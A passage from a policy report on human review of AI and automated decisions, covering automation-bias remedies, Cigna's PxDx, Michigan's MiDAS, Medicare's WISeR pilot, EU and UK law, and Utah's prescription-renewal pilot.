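### Remedies

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's make that first judgment independently, but the experiments do not show that this improves the final decision. In one part of their study, Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists read each case without the AI before reading it with the AI, and found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 and fell for 26, and both groups rated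 the AI as more influential than the other students did. Students in both groups could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had improved their answers.

Deciding first also takes most of the labor the AI was supposed to save. It may be more useful as an occasional measurement, like the refund shop's blind recheck of 300 refunds, than as a daily routine.

**Showing uncertainty and reasons.** Many designers display the AI's confidence or an explanation next to its answer, hoping people will check doubtful answers more carefully. Neither feature made a significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. In the radiology experiment, the AI gave probabilities, and the radiologists did worse when those probabilities indicated uncertainty.

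A warning from an independent source may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 physicians trained in AI were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

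This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, and running three more models costs little compared with a physician's time. But the researchers inserted the errors by hand, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because the case is misleading or because medical texts repeat a falsehood, other models may well make the same mistake and show a green light. The trial didn't test how well the warnings would work in such cases.

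The form of an explanation also seems to matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because it contains claims the radiologist can compare with the image.

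**Feedback and rewards.** In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. When these participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted the AI's correct answers slightly more often, so they were more discerning and not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

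A lack of feedback may also explain some of the poor results in the wider literature. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers. The typical participant did 30 trials in one session and was never told when the AI was wrong. In experiments that showed explanations, humans working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when there was no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and tended to do better when there was (*g* = 0.30). None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so other differences between them could be responsible. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it randomly.

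For many organizations, the practical obstacle is finding out whether a reviewer's decision was right. Unlike someone solving a puzzle with a known answer, a refund clerk may never learn whether a kettle really arrived cracked. Somebody has to investigate a sample of cases properly, and the results may come weeks after the clerk has forgotten the cases.

An employer can make reviewers wait before they approve something, or limit how many cases they handle in a day. None of the experiments above tested either measure. The time-pressure result suggests that extra time would make reviewers more accurate in general, but not much less likely to adopt a wrong answer once they have seen it. The Pakistani physicians were in no hurry, and the flawed advice still misled them. Reviewers probably need a task during the pause, such as opening the original record. Halving each reviewer's caseload would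 double the number of reviewers needed.

Airports use software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, so that supervisors can see whether the screeners are paying attention. An organization could similarly plant known errors among an AI's proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. The planted-error experiments show that this works as a measurement, but they do not test whether it keeps reviewers alert over many months.

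The main advantage of planting errors is speed. If 2% of the refund shop's proposals are wrong, a clerk has to review about 5,000 of them to see 100 real errors, and someone else has to find those errors before anyone can score her. The shop could instead plant 100 errors over a few months. If she caught 44, the managers would know her true catch rate was probably between 34% and 54%, and could interpret her override rate accordingly. The clerk would spend time on 100 fake cases, and the software would have to block payment on every planted error she approved. Telling her afterward which errors she missed would also give her feedback that ordinary cases rarely provide.

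## Insurance and benefit claims: which decisions need a person

The refund shop let its AI pay small damage claims on its own but never refuse one. Much of American health insurance is moving toward the same rule, under which software may approve a claim by itself but only a qualified person may deny it. Approvals then fall under delegated routing.

The case for the rule depends on who bears the loss from a mistake and who can correct it. An insurer that wrongly pays a $400 bill loses $400, and it employs auditors to find such payments. If it wrongly refuses the bill, the patient may owe the $400 and has to notice the mistake, work out the reason and appeal. Customers appealed only about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials insurers issued in 2021, according to federal data that Rogin cited on PBS News Hour, so nearly all the denials stood, whether or not they were correct.

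Approving a claim can also do harm, since a needless back operation can injure the patient as well as waste money. A more serious problem is that the person who has to make the denial may only click a button. In the experiments, reviewers missed many AI errors even when they had time to look. The rule also means that only doubtful claims reach a doctor, because software has already approved the easy ones. A doctor who expects most of these claims to fail has less reason to open the file.

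### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The health insurer Cigna had company doctors sign every denial in a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". An algorithm compared the test or procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flagged any pair that Cigna did not consider acceptable. The doctors signed the denials in batches, as Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). Former employees told them the doctors saw no patient records and used no medical judgment.

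Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents obtained by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Because 1.2 seconds is an average, a few claims could have had careful reviews, but spending five minutes on just one claim in 250 would have used up all 100 hours.

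Cigna replied that PxDx checks the codes on common, inexpensive procedures so that it can pay doctors faster. It also said that the check does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. A patient whose claim is denied at that point has already been treated but can still be left with the bill.

Policyholders sued Cigna over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

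### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency took people out of fraud decisions from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, when its new computer system, MiDAS, operated without human backup, according to Government Technology. The system looked for cases where a worker's information did not match the employer's, and it could then issue a finding of fraud. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average.

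Workers had little chance to answer. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the procedure using court documents and interviews with attorneys. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to a mailbox on the benefits website, which many recipients had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to respond. They then received a letter accusing them of fraud and had 30 days to appeal before MiDAS started taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency had also laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud, so it could not easily have returned the work to people.

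A mismatch between records is weak evidence of fraud, partly because of how the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency handled wages. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. If the agency spreads her wages evenly over the quarter, she seems to have earned $500 a week while claiming to be unemployed. This averaging was a factor in 72% of a later group of reversals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

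Under pressure from federal officials, the agency reviewed 22,427 of the cases that the computer had decided alone. It found that 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It then began rechecking about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 it had rechecked 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872 (47.5%).

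The lower error rate does not prove that staff caught half of the mistakes. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, so they may have handled the ones with better evidence. "Some involvement" might also mean anything from a full investigation to a minor clerical step. But an agency that wrongly accuses people in almost half of the cases its staff have worked on clearly needs to do more than include a person somewhere in the process.

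On April 29, 2014, an administrative law judge attributed a fraud finding to a "glitch" in MiDAS, more than 15 months before the agency stopped issuing automatic findings. State auditors later found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). They also found that many people had received inadequate notice and so could not appeal in time. A demotion rule based on appeal results might have stopped the system in 2014 if enough people had known they could appeal.

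Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud determinations. The state reached a $20 million settlement with victims in 2022. According to University of Michigan (2024), about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and had waited nearly nine years for the money.

PxDx and MiDAS both compared records with fixed rules and did not depend on modern AI. A more accurate model would have made fewer mistakes, but it would not have given the Cigna doctors time to read a file or prompted Michigan's workers to check their mailboxes.

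### What state laws now require

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not just group data, and state regulators may inspect it.

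As written, California's law would bar a doctor from signing a denial without opening the file. But the state sets no minimum time for the doctor's review, only a deadline for the plan's decision, and the law leaves regulators to determine whether the doctor considered the record.

Other states have written the restriction differently. Arizona's HB 2175 (2025) requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas's SB 815 (2025) bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". The Texas wording is the strictest of the three, though it is hard to say when a doctor who accepts a system's recommendation has let it partly make the decision. The same question has come up in European law.

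State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, or to traditional Medicare, the federal government's own insurance for older and disabled people.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Doctors treating patients in traditional Medicare have rarely needed approval in advance. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot, WISeR, that changed this for some services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS considers these services vulnerable to waste or fraud. It hired six companies, mostly technology firms, to review requests and encouraged them to use AI.

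A doctor can ask the company for approval before treatment, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before payment. Medicare's ordinary claims contractor generally pays if the company approves and must deny the claim if the company does not. For this reason, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Before the launch, CMS (2025) promised that denials would come from "licensed clinicians, not machines". Doctors whose requests are rejected may resubmit them as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with a clinician.

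CMS had evidence from earlier Medicare programs that required approval in advance. The Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the official notice of the pilot, describes large reductions in spending on the services that required approval. It also reports that a program for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips did not harm quality of care or access to it. But Medicare's ordinary contractors ran those programs, and Medicare pays them for the cost of reviewing claims. The evidence therefore supported requiring approval in advance much more than it supported giving the decision to companies that use AI and earn money from denials.

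About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio's requests, told CMS that its product was incomplete and had not been fully tested. According to records released in September 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had sued for them, Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the work was finished. This was a sensible fallback under the asymmetric rule, because software that can only approve may waste money but cannot wrongly refuse anyone. Even so, doctors in Ohio complained in March of waiting weeks for an answer.

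### Paying reviewers from the savings

Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS pays the companies for each qualifying denial of a request made in advance, but not for approvals. To calculate the payment, CMS starts with average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of its decisions.

Several provisions limit the incentive to deny. The company gets only one payment per patient for each service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and pays for every review. It earns nothing for a denial if the doctor resubmits successfully within 120 days, according to National Law Review, and CMS can take back the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can end the contract of a company that performs badly.

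The adjustment for quality is small, however. EFF found in the released records that low scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands, and it makes 1,000 sound denials for $100,000. It then adds 200 wrong ones, half of which nobody successfully challenges, and its earnings rise to $110,000. A 5% penalty leaves $104,500, so it has still gained from the errors. A 10% penalty leaves $99,000, so it has lost slightly. (The example ignores the cost of resubmissions and the risk of losing the contract.)

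The clinician who must confirm each denial works for the company that profits from it. The safeguard is therefore less independent than the phrase "licensed clinicians, not machines" suggests, though this does not mean that the clinician denies good claims. Yaver (2026) notes in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that doctors have the opposite incentive, because traditional Medicare pays them for each service and can encourage them to order too many.

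### What WISeR has done so far

Neprash and Barnett compared use of the targeted services in the six states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026. Steroid injections for back pain quickly fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the drop.

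The reduction in injections had already shrunk from about 21% in the first quarter of 2026 to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned what the companies wanted to see, or the companies may have fixed early faults. For the other services, the reduction fell only from 21% to 18%.

Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether patients had lost wasteful care or care they needed. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of AI, since any new approval requirement might have discouraged doctors. The paperwork probably kept doctors from requesting some of the missing treatments. Requiring a clinician for every denial does not help patients whose doctors never made a request, because there is no denial to review.

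Data on the decisions are incomplete. In Texas, the company initially approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review, according to early figures relayed by Healthcare Dive. If both numbers cover the same requests, people approved 22 of every 38 that were not initially approved, or 58%, so they were evidently not denying requests automatically. The initial review may also have been very strict, and nobody has published a check of the 16% that were still not approved after human review. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, approved 92% of requests at least in part, though for a different mix of services.

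EFF's records show that two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington State, denied more requests than it approved. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that in March CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" and complained of blank or incomplete decision letters. CMS also sent warnings to three other companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three. At one point Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, though it said the problem was technical and did not affect its clinical reviews.

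Missing letters matter for the same reason as Michigan's unread mailboxes, which is that patients cannot easily contest decisions they have not received. A doctor who gets a blank letter does not know what to correct. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete took four to eight weeks just to be approved. Neither the letters nor the survey shows how many patients missed necessary care.

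WISeR was still running in early December 2026, despite several attempts to stop it. GAO had found in May that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before starting. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead was due to expire on December 11. CMS had also postponed two services, deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive spinal operation, "to allow additional time for operational readiness", according to Georgetown University's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

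### Beyond naming a human

A rule that requires a person to make denials could also specify what that person must see. SB 1120 comes closest to this by listing what the doctor must consider. An insurer's software could enforce such a list by disabling the denial button until the doctor has opened the patient's record and entered a reason specific to the case. A regulator could then compare the access log with the denials to find any made without a review. The log couldn't prove that a review was good, because a doctor can open a record without reading it.

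Regulators could also collect review times and investigate when they fall below what the work plausibly requires, or when a doctor's daily caseload leaves too little time for it. An average of 1.2 seconds, for example, is enough to show that nobody is reading the files. A fixed minimum would be too long for a duplicate bill and too short for a complicated back operation, and reviewers could wait it out without reading the file.

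The financial incentive is easier to fix. Medicare could pay the WISeR companies a flat fee for each review, whatever the outcome, much as it covers the ordinary contractors' costs. This would remove the reward for denying a borderline request without creating one for approving it. The companies would still want to please CMS, which hopes to save money, and a flat fee encourages speed, so someone would have to check the quality of their reviews.

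Reversal rates on appeal are the obvious check, and MiDAS shows how useful they can be, but they are hard to interpret when few people appeal. ProPublica reported that, after the report on PxDx, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna citing figures in which about 80% of appealed denials of advance approval were overturned. Those figures did not cover the commercial plans she was asking about. An 80% reversal rate does not mean that 80% of all denials are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If patients contest only two denials in 1,000, the rate is very weak evidence about the other 998. The rate can also improve for a bad reason, such as notices that never arrive.

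A better measure would come from having independent clinicians decide a random sample of all denials again, without seeing the first result. Michigan learned its 93% error rate by rechecking cases whether or not workers had appealed, but only after it had accused tens of thousands of people. A much smaller monthly sample from the start would have revealed an error rate that high almost at once. Publishing the results would help too. When Think Global Health asked the WISeR companies about denials for *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, the companies for Texas and Oklahoma referred the questions to CMS.

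A rule about denials should also cover requests that nobody answers. In WISeR, a patient whose request sits in a queue goes without the treatment or risks having to pay for it, although no clinician has decided anything. CMS could treat any request still unanswered after 72 hours as approved, so that a backlog would cost Medicare money instead of leaving patients in pain. But as long as the companies earn money only from denials, a deadline would also give them a reason to deny requests hastily in the last hour.

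## European law on when advice counts as a decision

While American insurance laws single out denials and require a person to make them, European data-protection law restricts any important decision that no person makes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing to refund a $40 kettle would probably not affect the customer seriously enough to qualify.

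An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A bank whose software refuses loans could hire someone to click "confirm" on each refusal, or buy scores from another company, which could then say it only gives advice. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on a case involving bought scores.

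### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

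OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit scoring could itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 sets three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must seriously affect the person. The score met this condition because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

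The judges also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, borrowers would have nobody to ask for an explanation of their scores. SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank generally could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores.

The ruling still allows credit scores, but a score that counts as an automated decision is lawful only under one of the exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorized SCHUFA's scoring, and that court seriously doubted that it did.

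### What the ruling means for advisory systems

SCHUFA's scores were advisory, like the refund desk's recommendations, because a score had no effect until a lender acted on it. The CJEU looked at what usually happened after a low score and gave no weight to the scores being called advisory. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. That goes slightly beyond the judgment, which did not examine what bank staff did. The judges treated the score itself as the decision, so they avoided the question of whether anyone's review was genuine.

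That question is harder to avoid when the same organization runs the system and employs the reviewers. An employer that scores job applicants with its own software has to argue that its recruiters actually make the decisions. The CJEU's reasoning suggests that judges would ask how often the recruiters depart from the score, but the ruling concerned a three-party arrangement and does not settle the point.

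The judgment also doesn't define how much reliance is too much. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice. Suppose 200 loan applicants get low scores. A bank that refuses 196 of them clearly resembles the lenders in OQ's case. It is unclear whether a bank that refuses 140 does. Allegheny County's supervisors overrode the mandatory label so often that they were far from following the tool in almost all cases.

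The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of influence. Loan officers who never saw the scores might have refused 190 of the same 200 people because of low incomes and missed payments, and then the scores changed very little. The bank could check this by running the score in shadow mode on a sample of applications. Without such a comparison, an accurate advisory system looks more like a decision-maker than an inaccurate one does, because staff have fewer reasons to reject its advice. A bank might also be tempted to have staff override a few scores just to make them look independent.

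### Clerks in Polish job centers

Polish job centers used software to categorize unemployed people between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The same office used the software and employed the people who reviewed its output. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how a clerk interviewed each person at a computer and the software assigned the person to one of three categories. The category determined what help the person could get.

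About 33% of unemployed people were assigned to the category for those supposedly lacking "employment potential". They lost access to most job-market programs and could not appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely than others to be assigned to this category.

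HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that the designers expected the software to advise and the clerk to make the final decision, but that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. Others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the category to suit what the unemployed person expected. An override rate would not have distinguished these last two groups, since a clerk could change a category after careful judgment or to avoid an argument.

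In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centers found the system useless in their daily work and 80% thought it should change. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the scheme to the Constitutional Court, and the government later scrapped it. The commissioner's main objection was that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use, so the case did not test whether a clerk who simply accepts the computer's answer has made a decision.

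### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers advice as well as automated decisions. It bans some AI practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used to judge creditworthiness, screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Such systems can be exempt from the high-risk class if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, unless they profile people. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, the European Commission's draft guidelines would still count a system as high-risk when its human reviewer has no real power to change the result.

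Article 14 is addressed to providers, the companies that develop the systems. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires them to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
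- intervene, or stop the system safely

The oversight has to match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. At least two competent people must also separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this second requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

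People who know about automation bias can still be misled by it. The Pakistani physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, and flawed recommendations still misled them. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticize how the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers, the organizations that use the systems. A provider can put a warning on the screen but does not decide how many cases a reviewer handles in a day or whether her manager discourages overrides.

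The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. They must also inform people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses makes, or helps to make, decisions about them, so calling the system advisory does not remove this duty. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must report it and suspend use.

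Suspension is like demotion, except that it takes the system out of use instead of returning it to an earlier stage. The other duties are weaker than they look. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act places only minimal obligations on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. Article 26 sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and deployers do not have to measure whether their reviewers catch errors. An insurer could appoint well-qualified doctors and still give them too little time to read the files.

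None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
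| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The amendments did not change the oversight requirements of Articles 14 and 26, but they softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support the development of "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

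### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same phrase appears in the law enforcement rules, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

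The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, published its draft interpretation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. The consultation ran until May 29, and Hogan Lovells expected a final version that summer. The draft also gives "decision" a broad meaning, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*.

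According to the summary for employers in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, a person's involvement counts only if they can influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. On that reading, staging can pass the test if the reviewer really considers each case. Even careful retrospective review fails the test because the decision has already taken effect.

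Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender may let software alone refuse loans if it informs applicants and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

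This approach gives companies less reason to employ a token reviewer, since they can automate lawfully without one. But the applicant has to start the challenge, and American patients very rarely appealed their insurance denials. A right of challenge probably protects people best when the notice is clear and objecting takes little effort.

Many British organizations do not seem to meet the new standard. The ICO studied more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

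### Green's objection to oversight rules

A stricter definition of human involvement helps only if people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they give false reassurance because people mostly cannot correct an algorithm reliably. Agencies can then adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm.

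The experiments described earlier support much of the claim about ability, since reviewers missed many planted errors. The claim that oversight rules legitimize bad systems is harder to prove, because it depends on what agencies would have done without those rules. Medicare's promise that clinicians would make the denials in WISeR shows how an agency can use a human reviewer to reassure the public. But Michigan adopted MiDAS with no human backup, so some agencies evidently do not need a human reviewer to justify adopting a system.

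Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead of the individual reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. None of the policies he surveyed required an agency to test beforehand how people performed when working with the algorithm.

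The main reply is that oversight works under some conditions, which the law should require. Sterz and colleagues take this view in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), where they judge oversight by whether it reduces risk. They argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, control over her own actions, and intentions that suit the role. Cigna's doctors could refuse to sign a denial but lacked the relevant information because they saw no patient records. A Polish clerk who changed a category to please the person at the desk had the power to correct the computer but may not have been trying to correct it.

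*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It adds that errors must be detectable and that the available interventions must work. This account is more hopeful than Green's, but it supports his demand for evidence, because an agency has to measure harm to know whether its reviewers reduce it.

Another reason to involve people does not depend on their catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can change the outcome. The rights to be heard and to contest a decision under Article 22 serve this purpose even if the official is no more accurate than the software. But these rights require only that a person be available on request, so they do not justify paying someone to approve every routine case.

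A practical objection to Green's proposal is that an agency cannot observe how its staff use a system before they have it. Shadow mode only partly solves this, because it doesn't test whether reviewers would notice mistakes. The agency could test that by having staff review proposals for old cases, with some errors planted in them. Such a trial would be cheap compared with the $20 million that Michigan paid its victims. However, staff may be more alert in a trial than after a year on the job.

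### Whether the law requires a promotion gate

Neither Article 22 nor its British replacement requires a promotion gate. An organization that wants to automate a decision needs a legal ground or safeguards, but neither law sets an error rate the system must beat or requires named people to sign off on evidence.

The AI Act comes closer to a system of gates by requiring checks before deployment. Providers will have to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use credit scores, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and describe their human oversight before first use. But describing the oversight does not show that it works, and the checks do not form a sequence of gates between advice, staging and delegated routing.

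Green's proposal would create a gate at adoption, but an agency could still give the system more authority in small steps afterward. Allegheny County introduced its low-risk default two years after it adopted the screening tool, and later extended the default to more families. To cover such changes, the proposal would have to require fresh evidence and approval for each increase in authority.

The AI Act's exemption for older systems leaves a similar gap. Suppose a private bank installs an advisory credit model in 2026 and in 2029 lets it refuse loans without a loan officer. This gives the model much more authority, but the bank may have changed only a setting in its own workflow. If that is not a significant change in the model's design, the high-risk duties still do not apply. Article 22 of the GDPR does apply, so the bank needs a valid exception and may have to let applicants have a person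 intervene if they ask. But the bank does not have to show that the model's three years of advice were good enough to justify the change.

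## Prescription renewals in Utah: review first, then sampling

European law lets a bank give its credit model more authority without producing new evidence, whereas Utah has at least written down the steps for one medical AI. In October 2025, the state signed a contract with Doctronic, a New York company with a medical chatbot, that lets the company's AI renew prescriptions in three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, physicians check every renewal afterward, and in the third they check only a sample.

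Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend such rules for one company so officials can study a new product in use. Doctronic's service opened to patients in January 2026.

### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, includes a list of 192 drugs. Some are mild, such as melatonin and vitamin E. Many are common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat but can also disturb the heart's rhythm.

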